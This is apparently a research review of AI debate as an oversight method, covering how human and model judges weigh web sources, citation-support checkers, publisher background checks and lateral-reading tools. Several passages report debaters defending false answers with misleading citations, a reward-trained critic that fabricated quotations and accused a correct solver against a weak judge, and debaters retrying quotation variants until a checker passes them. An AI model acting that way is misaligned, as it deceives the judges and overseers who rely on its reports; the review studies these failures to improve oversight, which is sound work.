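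Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. People scored only slightly better after a debate than if they had always reported 50%, and much worse after a consultancy.

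### Model judges and imitation people

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judged debates about as accurately as the human judges, with accuracies of 69.8% and 70.7%. In some of these debates, GPT-4o was both debater and judge, so the debater's main advantage over the judge was having the sources.

GPT-4o judged more accurately when it was told to judge as if it were one of the human participants. The prompt gave that person's age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters also had these details and 77.3% when they didn't.

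It isn't clear that the personas caused the improvement. The persona prompts also included instructions about evidence that might help any model judge better, such as to challenge claims without a proper citation and to notice when a debater repeated evidence without adding anything. The personas also didn't make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with them 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one.

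A newer study by Carro and colleagues found a larger difference between people and models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). Each person judged only one debate, so practice couldn't affect the result. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but didn't change significantly with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

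Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both models were already right on most questions, which left little room for debate to help. The human judges started with much lower accuracy, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic.

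After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people a different question on the same topic. They report that the benefit carried over, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Groups of human judges improved from 45.8% to 65.3% with a weighted vote, while groups of model judges did not improve significantly, even with more members. When the members were all alike and discussed the case, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Adding copies of the same model to a panel may therefore do little to correct a shared mistake.

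These results show that people can benefit from debate on unfamiliar subjects. But the debates relied on a gap in ability, and the judge could see all the text, so the results provide little evidence about how judges treat web sources.

### Where the sources came from

In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues collected web pages for each claim beforehand, so the debaters didn't browse the web themselves. The researchers took the top 15 Google results and added other pages where necessary. Factual pages, which supported the correct answer, were easy to find, but finding misinformation pages, which supported the wrong one, often required targeted searches of unreliable sites or looking through lower-ranked results.

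This design makes the quality of the sources a clue to the answer. A judge could often choose correctly by siding with whichever debater cited the more reputable sources, without understanding the arguments. On the open web, a debater defending a false answer would also look for reputable pages, so this strategy would work less well.

GPT-4o expanded the short extracts in the search results to give the debaters enough material to cite, and the debaters read this expanded text rather than the pages themselves. The researchers say they took care to reflect the original content, but they give no error rate. If GPT-4o added a detail that wasn't on the page, a debater could attribute it to the page by mistake.

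No program compared the debaters' words with the pages. The debaters tagged important phrases, and in the persona version their instructions told them to write in their own words and tag only five to ten words at a time, so the tagged phrases were often paraphrases. The persona judges' instructions still counted evidence as "verified" if it had a tagged phrase and a web address, so a debater could meet the requirement by tagging any phrase and adding an address. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, "verified" meant that a program had found the quotation in the text.

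### What judges asked about the sources

Rahman and colleagues published 14 sample transcripts in which the AI cited web addresses. The statements contain numbered citations, and the addresses appear in a list at the end. The judge doesn't ask who runs a cited website or whether it is trustworthy in any of the 14 transcripts.

It isn't clear whether the human judges saw the web addresses, and none of the four in these transcripts mentions one. They evidently saw the marked words, since one judge praised the "green highlighted phrases" for fitting grammatically into the text. The closest they came to assessing a source was to ask whether a debater's studies had limitations and how the data were collected for a review in *The Lancet*, a medical journal.

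The model judges were told how the debaters would mark web addresses, so they could probably read the addresses. They asked more about evidence than the human judges did, often requesting sample sizes or a direct citation, but they sometimes accepted poor answers.

In one consultancy, the claim was that the new coronavirus belongs to the same species as the virus behind the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak. The claim is true, but the consultant had to argue against it. It cited a paper by the international committee that classifies viruses and admitted that both viruses fall under "Severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus". That is the name of the species, but the consultant called it a "species group" and described the two viruses as separate entities within it. The judge, GPT-4o with a sceptic's persona, asked twice for direct evidence from the committee. The consultant gave the same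 web address each time, and the judge decided the claim was false.

In another case, the consultant argued against the true claim that children are less susceptible to infection than adults. According to one of its own sources, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, people under 20 were about half as susceptible as older people. The model judge asked about the contradiction. The consultant replied that the age range included teenagers, who might differ from younger children, and the judge sided with the consultant.

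A third consultant argued that an early vaccine had produced only a small increase in antibodies, at 1.9 to 4.6 times the level in recovered patients. When asked for a comparison, it cited another vaccine with a "stronger" response of 3.8 times. The judge accepted this too, although 3.8 is within the range the consultant had just called small.

These are failures to check whether a source supports the claim. The judges didn't need to open a page to notice the problem, because it was visible in what the consultant had written. An opponent would have had good reason to point it out.

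Other problems were harder to see. The consultant in the species debate credited a statement to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, but linked to Congressman Emanuel Cleaver's website. The page may have repeated the agency's words accurately, but a judge who read only the sentence would have thought the CDC was the source. In a session about eye protection, the consultant, who was defending the right answer, cited the *Lancet* review through three different pages, including an eye-care news site and a press-release service, so a judge who treated each link as a separate source would have counted one review three times.

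Asking for details helps only if somebody can check them. In a separate consultancy without web sources, the consultant argued against the true claim that men had been less likely than women to take precautions against the virus. It mentioned a study in the *Journal of Health Psychology* without giving a title or author. When the model judge asked about the sample, the consultant said it included more than 2,000 people. When the judge asked about other factors that could explain the result, the consultant said the researchers had allowed for them. The judge could not check whether the study existed, and it chose the wrong answer.

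The researchers published these sessions as illustrations, so they can't show how common such mistakes were.

### Why accuracy doesn't measure source assessment

A judge can reach the right verdict without assessing a source correctly. In one debate, the false claim was that Facebook groups supporting vaccines were smaller than groups opposing them. Both sides cited the same study in *Nature*. In all three rounds, the debater defending the claim described the anti-vaccine groups as "numerically smaller", which contradicted its own position. The honest debater never used this contradiction and insisted that the study did not compare the groups' sizes. The judge still chose the right answer, because the debater defending the false claim had produced no evidence for it.

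A judge can also assess the evidence reasonably and still be marked wrong. Another debate was about the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. The dataset labels this claim false. The debater arguing that it was false conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first, but argued that women keep theirs for longer. The human judge thought this changed the subject and called the claim true. The study counts this as an error, but the disagreement was about what the claim meant, not whether a website was credible.

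The two debaters could also cite equally good sources. In a debate on whether children face a high risk of complications, both cited the same Mayo Clinic page. One used it to show that babies under a year old were more at risk, and the other to show that only 1.5% of children with COVID-19 had needed hospital treatment. Knowing that the Mayo Clinic is reliable would not have helped the judge choose between the two debaters.

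Although the researchers had collected misinformation pages, the AI in these transcripts usually defended wrong answers with respectable sources, such as the CDC, the WHO and scientific journals. The least impressive sources included a heating and cooling company's blog and a diagnostics firm's website. At least in these sessions, judges mostly needed to work out what a source meant for the claim, and the publisher's reliability mattered less.

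Researchers could test whether source names influence verdicts by swapping the names of the two sides' sources, as the earlier tests did with labels. To measure whether that influence is useful, they would also need debates in which the more reliable source supports the wrong answer.

### The opponent as a critic of sources

An opposing debater can do some of the checking that a judge can't. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to look for persuasion strategies in the sessions. Both models found the strategy "conflicting evidence" in about 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies.

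This figure shows that debaters often contradicted each other with facts, but it doesn't show how often they attacked a source, because the category covers any facts or data that contradict the other side's claims. No category covers attacks on sources alone, but "critical thinking" comes closer. It includes questioning the sources behind a belief, as well as logic and evidence in general, and the models found it in 25% to 28% of debates.

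The transcripts contain a few good criticisms of how a debater used a source. In one debate, a debater had to argue against the true claim that most recovered patients make antibodies. It cited a report on a Fudan University study because some patients in the study had no detectable antibodies. The other debater pointed out that, according to the same report, 94% of the patients had higher antibody levels than people who had never been infected. The judge went from calling the claim false with a confidence of 61 to calling it true with a confidence of 85. The judge didn't mention the study when explaining this decision, so the criticism may not have been decisive.

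Debaters missed other opportunities to challenge an opponent's evidence. In a debate about whether the virus is genetically dissimilar to coronaviruses found in pangolins, both sides agreed that the match was about 90%. The debater arguing for "dissimilar" said that virologists normally require more than 95% to call two viruses closely related. It gave no source for this threshold, but placed it next to the 90% figure, which did have a citation. The judge asked twice for more information about the threshold, and the debater just repeated the number. The opponent never pointed out that the threshold had no source, and the judge chose the wrong answer.

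None of the debaters in the seven debates with web addresses attacked a publisher. They were instructed to analyse the other side's evidence critically and point out claims without evidence, but not to investigate who had published the evidence. They also had no search tool, so they couldn't have practised lateral reading.

Debaters can use an opponent's own source against it more easily than they can attack a publisher. When the debater quoted the 94% figure, it didn't have to convince the judge that the report was reliable, because the other side had already relied on it. To attack a publisher, a debater needs another source, which the other side can dispute.

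The argument can stop at a source the judge already trusts or at a fact both debaters accept. It can also stop because the debaters run out of turns, which favors whoever speaks last. In the antibody debate, the dishonest side introduced a new study in its final statement, when the other side could no longer answer. The study concerned antibodies that attack the body's own tissues and had little to do with the claim. The judge wasn't convinced, but a better-chosen source might have worked.

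### Criticism with nothing behind it

A debater that gains from discrediting its opponent may do so even when there is nothing wrong with the opponent's argument. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained their solver and critic on mathematics problems. Their debates contain no web sources, but they show that a critic can learn to do this when a weaker model's votes decide its reward.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem by writing much longer critiques. Word limits restored the balance, but Kenton and colleagues warn that they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. This would be a serious problem for criticizing sources, because explaining who owns a website, how the debater knows, and why it matters takes more words than calling the site unreliable.

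With the limits in place and a judge that could reason step by step, the critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the solution had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge, and it complained about ambiguous wording in the problem, which rarely won a majority of the votes. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even though its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. The reward influenced the critic more than the instructions did, so telling a debater to criticise sources fairly may not work for long.

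The critic behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. It routinely made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, using bold type and capital letters. The judge was easily persuaded, even though it could see both the problem and the solution. A judge who can't open a cited web page has even less protection against an opponent who invents a damaging quotation from it. A program that matches quotations against the page would catch this, but only if it also checks the opponent's quotations.

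The solver did considerably better when it could reply. With one rebuttal, it was almost as accurate under the weakened judge as it had been under the stronger judge without a rebuttal. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics again, even though the solver's replies used bold type, capitals and accusations of their own. This suggests that a debater that cites a web source should always have a turn to answer an attack on that citation.

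In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics that had access to the correct answers. One learned fairly well to classify solutions as right or wrong. Another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was either inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict. A debater might likewise find out that a website is untrustworthy and still fail to persuade the judge.

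### When a debate persuades readers of the wrong answer

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ED2D, a system in which two teams debate whether a news claim is true. Each team has four copies of GPT-4o with different roles. Partway through the debate, the system picks up to five names or concepts from the claim, looks them up on Wikipedia and labels each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or neither. The debaters can then use these passages.

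A panel of model judges scores each team on factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics. The two teams' scores on each point must add up to seven, which prevents ties. ED2D therefore scores sources explicitly, unlike the COVID-19 study. But the retrieved evidence comes from Wikipedia, so the judges have few publishers to compare. The overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the source scores are any good.

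Han and colleagues tested ED2D on 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had examined in the first half of 2025. ED2D judged 77.9% of them correctly, compared with 74.1% for an earlier version without the Wikipedia search. Evidence helped more when a single model answered without a debate, raising its accuracy from 60.0% to 69.4%. This fits the view that some of the benefit of debate with sources comes from having more facts.

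They then tested how ED2D's explanations affected 200 people. One hundred saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other 100 saw claims it had misjudged. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly under four conditions.

| Claims | Control | ED2D's explanation | Snopes report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
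| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

The explanations were about as persuasive when they were wrong as when they were right. Correct explanations raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points, and incorrect ones lowered it by 17 to 18. People who also read the accurate Snopes report resisted the wrong explanations better, but they still did worse than people who read only the Snopes report.

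These readers saw an account of a debate that the system had already decided, so they were more like judges in a consultancy than judges of an open debate. Such an account can include arguments from both sides and still lead readers towards the system's conclusion.

ED2D correctly judged 81% of the false claims and 74% of the true ones. If the claims in the table are typical, a rough calculation suggests that its explanations, including the wrong ones, would raise readers' accuracy by an average of about 10 points on false claims and 6 points on true ones. For readers who already have the Snopes report, the average change is less than one point in either direction, because the harm from wrong explanations cancels out the small benefit of correct ones. The explanations would therefore be most useful for claims that no professional fact-checker has examined yet, where readers are also least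 likely to notice the system's mistakes.

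## Tools and rules that help a judge check sources

The judges in the COVID-19 debates couldn't open the cited pages, and they missed some problems that were visible in the debaters' own words. Software can do some of a judge's source checking. Some tools compare a claim with the passage cited for it, and others collect information about the publisher. Researchers have measured how accurate many of these tools are, but they have rarely tested whether the tools help debate judges reach better verdicts.

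### How a support checker works

A program that matches quotations word for word can't tell whether they support the debater's claim. A support checker tries to do this in three steps:

1. A language model splits the debater's statement into separate claims.
2. The program opens the cited page and picks out the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. A model labels each claim as supported by those passages, contradicted by them, or not addressed.

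Suppose a debater writes, "In 2021, the Free Breathing Institute found that plain cloth masks stop 95 per cent of airborne virus." In this invented example, the figure on the Institute's page applies to masks lined with kitchen paper, cloth alone did far worse, and the page has no date. A good checker would label the claim about plain cloth "contradicted" and the year "not addressed".

Each step can go wrong. If the model splits the sentence into "the Institute tested plain cloth masks" and "masks stopped 95 per cent of airborne virus", the page supports both halves and the false claim passes. It also passes if the program retrieves only the sentence with the 95 per cent figure. In the last step, a model may mark a detail as contradicted when the page simply doesn't address it, so an honest debater who took that detail from another source looks like a liar.

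Most automated checkers rely on a single model's answer. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that gives each part of a claim to several independent readers, and reports that it matches the best published checkers on a public test called LLM-AggreFact. Its developers finalized the system before testing began and ran each claim only once, so they couldn't tune it to the test.

### How well checkers agree with people

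LLM-AggreFact combines datasets in which people have marked whether a document supports a claim written by a model. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy:

BAcc = ½ × (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims flagged).

*HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average score of 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A checker that passes everything would score 50%. Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 60.2% to 90.0% across the 11 datasets, so a checker that works well on one kind of material may be nearly useless on another.

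Newer studies test checkers on particular kinds of documents. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether numbers in papers written by AI research agents were traceable. *GANDR* (2026) compared a checker of legal claims with two annotators trained in law. *RefVerifier* (2026) used eight scientific manuscripts to test a checker developed with small, cheap models.

| Study | Comparison with human labels |
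|---|---|
| *Beyond fabrication* | 91 of the 102 numbers that the model accepted were traceable, and it accepted 97% of all the traceable ones |
| *GANDR* | 80.2% of flags were right, and the tool flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators questioned |
| *RefVerifier* | The tool chose the right one of four verdicts 71% of the time |

The legal checker may catch a smaller share of questionable claims in ordinary use than it did in testing. Its figures imply that it passed 35 of the 131 claims on which the annotators agreed, and that the annotators questioned 11 of those 35. The test sample had equal numbers of claims from each of the tool's four verdicts, but in practice most claims may pass. If 80% passed, and the error rates for passed and flagged claims stayed the same, the tool would catch only about 39% of the claims that people would question.

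It was also much better at detecting a problem than at identifying the type. Its exact label matched the annotators' only 45.8% of the time, and its "miscited" label was right for just 15 of 35 claims. A judge could treat a flag as a reason to look at the passage, but shouldn't rely on the label.

The annotators labelled claims the tool had already split, so they couldn't find claims it had dropped. In the test on scientific manuscripts, people decided on verdicts without seeing the tool's answers, but they started from its proposed claims and passages. Both studies could therefore have missed errors from the earlier steps.

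*AtomCite* (2026) found that the automatically generated labels used to score citation checkers had errors large enough to reverse the checkers' ranking. It also found that models checked citations better from an image of the page than from extracted text alone, so images could help when text extraction mixes up a PDF's columns.

Human judges also make mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges who decided whether passages gave full, partial or no support to sentences in AI-written answers. Some of the human judges had not read the passages carefully. When GPT-4o and the original judge disagreed, another person and a different model both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge.

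Most of these disagreements involved partial support. This is a problem for debate because many misleading quotations partly support the claims they are cited for. For example, a quotation about wet masks partly supports a claim about masks in general, and a debater has a strong incentive to present it as full support.

Checking a number in two different ways can make a passing result more dependable. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude and a simpler program with fixed rules both checked the numbers. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable, but only 54% of the traceable numbers passed both checks. The paper recommends letting the fixed program approve what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. It also warns that failing to verify a claim is not evidence that the claim is false.

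### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose a tool checks 100 quotations, 20 of which are misleading. It catches 80% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore flags 16 misleading quotations and 8 fair ones, so 16 of its 24 flags are correct. Of the 76 quotations it passes, 4 are misleading.

When the tool passes a quotation, the chance that the quotation is misleading falls from 20% to about 5%. A flag raises that chance to 67%, so about one in three flagged quotations is fair. If only 5 of the 100 quotations were misleading, the tool would correctly flag 4 and wrongly flag 9 or 10, so most of its flags would be wrong.

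*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) similarly concludes that people must still review every flag from a tool that checks whether references exist, so the rate of false flags determines how much work the tool creates.

The calculation assumes that the debater submits each quotation once. A debater with access to the checker could test ten variants of a misleading quotation before speaking. Each has a 20% chance of passing, so if the checker's misses are independent, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

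Fair quotations pass 90% of the time on the first try, so a pass would barely distinguish them from misleading ones. If debaters retried only the misleading quotations, about 18 of the 90 that passed would mislead, or 20%, the same share as without a checker.

The checker's misses probably aren't independent, because whether it rejects all ten variants or passes the first may depend on whether it understands the passage. But a debater that learns from thousands of debates gets far more than ten tries, and training will reinforce whatever wording passes. Showing the judge every attempt would help within a single debate. To protect training, developers could also test the debater's quotations with a second checker whose results never affect the reward.

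### Ratings of websites and pages

A support checker does not check whether the page itself is right. The simplest aid for judging that is the website's rating from an organisation such as NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check, but many sites have none. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) used 40 sources in tests with people. Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29 of them, and nine of those were incomplete or lacked crucial information.

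Ratings can also influence which evidence reaches a judge. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that used website ratings to reorder search results before a model wrote a report from them. Reordering made the sources score higher for trustworthiness on the same kind of rating, but the paper calls for user studies to test whether readers' judgments improve. Similar reordering in a debate would push a reliable site with an unfairly low rating down the list, and the judge might never learn that the debaters had missed it.

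Other tools rate individual pages. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,996 sources that 12 AI systems and search tools returned for 100 questions. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight points: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, named authors, clear ownership, the website's reputation and layout. The sources GPT-5 cited scored highest overall.

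Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand to check the model's scores. The model's average error was between 0.37 and 0.56 points on seven of the measures and 0.91 on freshness. Jin and colleagues used the same 45 pages to choose the examples in the model's instructions, so its errors on new pages may be larger. One of the researchers also works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

For a debate judge, the choice of measures matters more than these errors. A clean layout, named authors and citations all raise a page's score, although Wineburg and McGrew found that such features can make an advocacy group look like a medical authority. The model scored only the text of the page and did no lateral reading. Minimumwage.com had a tidy page and named its owner, so it might have scored well with a model that didn't already know who was behind that owner.

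### Background checks on publishers

A judge can learn more from a short description of a publisher than from a score. Schlichtkrull calls such a description a media background check. It covers facts such as who owns and funds the publisher, what views it promotes and whether its stories have failed fact-checks.

His system runs seven fixed searches about the publisher and collects up to 30 results for each. A small model extracts an answer from each result, and a larger one, GPT-3.5, adds those answers to the description one at a time. This automates much of what the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study did by hand.

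Schlichtkrull compared the descriptions with human-written reports from Media Bias/Fact Check. With web search, GPT-3.5 recovered 26.1% of the facts and contradicted 6.3%. Without search, it recovered 22.7%. The scoring method was imperfect, since the human reports scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves. But some omissions were serious. Ten descriptions he examined by hand left out three failed fact-checks and two funding sources.

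The generated description of *Natural News*, a website that promotes conspiracy theories, had the correct owner and included a warning about false stories on vaccines. But it attributed most of the site's income to health product sales, while the human-written report attributed it to online advertising. A judge who saw only the generated description would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

Eleven researchers then answered questions using two web pages that disagreed, sometimes with generated background checks. They found it easier to decide which page to trust when they had the checks, rating the difficulty 1.95 out of 5 on average, versus 2.88 without them. Schlichtkrull doesn't report whether their answers were more accurate, so the checks could have made them more confident without improving their answers. The participants were specialists in fact-checking and related fields, and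 some looked up the source themselves when they had no check.

In a second test, GPT-4 answered questions using a single page, with or without a background check on the page's publisher. The researchers preferred the answer written with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the answer written without it in 26. They also found the answers written with checks less misleading. This is encouraging for model judges, which often fail to act on what they know about a source, but the test measured people's preferences, not whether GPT-4's answers were correct.

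A background check also relies on sources of its own. Schlichtkrull calls the problem "turtles all the way down", because a reader who doubts the check has to investigate the pages behind it, and then the pages behind those. The reader can stop only at a source they already trust.

### Assistants for lateral reading

Other tools help with the questions a careful reader would ask. *ReadProbe* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023) describes an early one, now mainly of historical interest. A user pasted in text, and an OpenAI model wrote five questions about it. The program searched Bing for each question and used the top three results to write a short answer with citations. Users in a pilot study liked it, but Zhang and Pradeep note that only a large study with a control group could show whether it helps people evaluate information.

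The idea led to two rounds of competition at TREC, an annual event run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to test search systems. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke describe the first in *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*. Teams had to generate ten questions about each of 50 news articles and find web pages to answer some of the questions.

The organisers illustrated the task with a New York Times opinion article claiming that mask mandates had done nothing. Their sample questions include whether an epidemiologist quoted in the article is an expert on mandates, and whether Cochrane, a health research organisation, really published a study showing that mandates don't work. The study was inconclusive, so the article's main problem was how it used its source. A high rating for Cochrane would have made that problem harder to notice.

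Professional assessors graded the teams' questions on a scale from −1 to 4. The best system, based on GPT-4o, averaged 2.8, just below the grade for a question that addresses the core of an article's trustworthiness.

In 2025, the teams also wrote background reports of up to 250 words. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke report the results in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*. For each of 30 articles, assessors did their own research, sometimes for hours, and listed questions about what a reader should know. The organisers' sample list, for an opinion article arguing that the media had wrongly blamed climate change for wildfires in Canada, covered the author's financial ties to oil companies. Essential questions were worth four points, useful ones two, and minor ones one.

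The best set of questions earned 35.4% of the available points, and the best report earned 23.0%. Full marks were impossible because the reports were short and could cite only a fixed collection of web pages, while the assessors had used the open web. Few reports contradicted the assessors' answers. More often, they left out what the assessors considered most important.

Zhang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, concludes that finding documents is no longer the main obstacle once a system has a good question. Models' questions were less varied than experts' questions and overlapped little with them. An opposing debater could ask the questions the models miss if it knows the subject well enough to see which ones would damage the other side's case.

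The assessors sometimes used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as correct answers, so a system could earn points by repeating a rating, even an unfair one.

### Whether checks improve verdicts

The most direct test of an aid inside a debate is Marcellino's experiment, which let the judge ask another model about particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won with each number of these checks.

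| Judge | No checks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Allowing a few checks made both judges worse. The larger judge made no mistakes in the 39 debates with twenty checks, but a judge with a true error rate of 7% could do the same by chance. This doesn't show that twenty checks are better than none, although a judge who can check almost everything would probably do well.

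Marcellino suspects that the checking model's wrong answers come more from the experiment's design than from a deep weakness in debate, and a better checker might prevent many of them. But even a perfect checker wouldn't stop a judge from crediting a debater for a true but irrelevant statement. Marcellino expects people to make both kinds of mistake too.

The experiment has other limits. Both judges came from the same family of models and are weak by current standards. Marcellino also couldn't tell whether the errors depended on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

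In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives scores instead of answers to its questions. Two copies of a model decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other the live web. Neither has to defend an assigned answer, and both are told to reach an accurate consensus, so this isn't AI debate in the usual sense.

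After each round, the system calculates two scores for each answer. The first, faithfulness, is the share of the answer's statements that the retrieved documents support, so an answer with four supported statements out of five scores 0.8. To calculate the second, answer relevance, a model writes several questions that the answer could be responding to, and the system measures how similar they are to the original question.

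The discussion ends early if both sides agree and their scores are high enough. Otherwise it continues for up to three rounds. If they still haven't settled the matter, a judge model reads the whole exchange, including the retrieved documents and the average scores.

The faithfulness score measures how well a web page supports a claim, not whether the page is right, so someone who accurately repeats a false page gets a perfect score. According to the judge's instructions, a higher score means "better alignment and greater reliability". The first part is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow.

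With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD labelled an average of 71.0% of claims correctly across four sets of 200, compared with 68.0% for a system that gathered its evidence once, before the discussion. The margin of error was about 6 points on each set, so this difference could be due to chance. The gap was much larger with Llama 3.3 70B, where Tool-MAD scored 74.0% and the other system scored 56.5%.

Jeong and colleagues also removed the rule that continued the discussion when scores were low. Accuracy fell on all four sets, by up to 4.5 percentage points, or nine claims out of 200. This supports using the scores to decide when more discussion is needed. It doesn't show that seeing the scores helps the judge, because they didn't test a version that kept the rule but hid the scores from the judge.

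Using two different sources of evidence seems to have mattered more. Average accuracy was 63.3% when both sides searched Wikipedia and 62.9% when both searched the web, about 8 points lower than when they searched different sources. This is a reason for a debate judge to give the two debaters different search tools, or at least to make sure they don't both depend on the same few pages.

One of the claims was about the police chief of Fort Myers, Florida. The web search found that he had recently died, so the claim was out of date, but the test's answer key still marked it as supported. A tool can therefore lower a judge's measured accuracy by finding evidence newer than the answer key.

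### Who chooses what to check, and what the judge sees

These aids differ in who decides what to check and in how much of the evidence reaches the judge.

| Aid | Who chooses what to check | What the judge gets |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation matching | A program checks every tagged quotation | A label |
| Marcellino's checks | The judge | A one-word or two-word answer |
| Tool-MAD | A program scores every answer | Scores and the retrieved documents |
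| Formal challenge in school debate | The opposing debater | The original source |
| Background check | A program can cover every publisher | A short description |

Marcellino's results show the risk of letting a judge who doesn't know which facts matter choose which statements to check. Letting debaters choose from their own statements would probably be worse, because they could pick ones that are true but irrelevant. An opponent has a better reason to find the weak point and may have read the page. But it could also waste the judge's time with groundless challenges, so it should be allowed only a few challenges.

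Checking every quotation means the judge doesn't have to choose which ones to check, but it produces more false alarms. At the 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier calculation, an honest debater who uses six quotations has a 47% chance of getting at least one false flag. A judge who doesn't know this could easily take the flag as proof of dishonesty.

Showing the passage lets the judge catch some of these errors. When Marcellino's checker wrongly rejected the statement that a penalty had been paid "without dispute", the judge saw only the answer "no". With the passage, the judge could have seen that the penalty was paid and that the text didn't mention a dispute. A judge who sees only a label must also trust the checker, which is risky because people in the ED2D experiment found the system's wrong explanations about as persuasive as its right ones.

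Passages take time to read, however, and people in the chatbot experiment by Ding and colleagues rarely checked the citations. A debate interface could put the passage beside the claim, with the checker's label underneath, so the judge doesn't have to click. None of these studies compares this layout with showing the label alone.

Rules can also make someone responsible for checking citations before the judge sees them. Courts are moving in this direction. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. *GauntletScore* reports that by November 2026 a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI content.

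Few people would have time to do this for every AI debate, but random checks might be enough to discourage cheating. Suppose a person checks two of a debater's six quotations, and the debater loses if either one is misleading. A debater with one misleading quotation gets caught a third of the time, assuming the checker always recognises it. If the debater would win 40% of its debates without the misleading quotation, using it would have to raise the debater's chance of persuading the judge to over 60% to be worth the risk.
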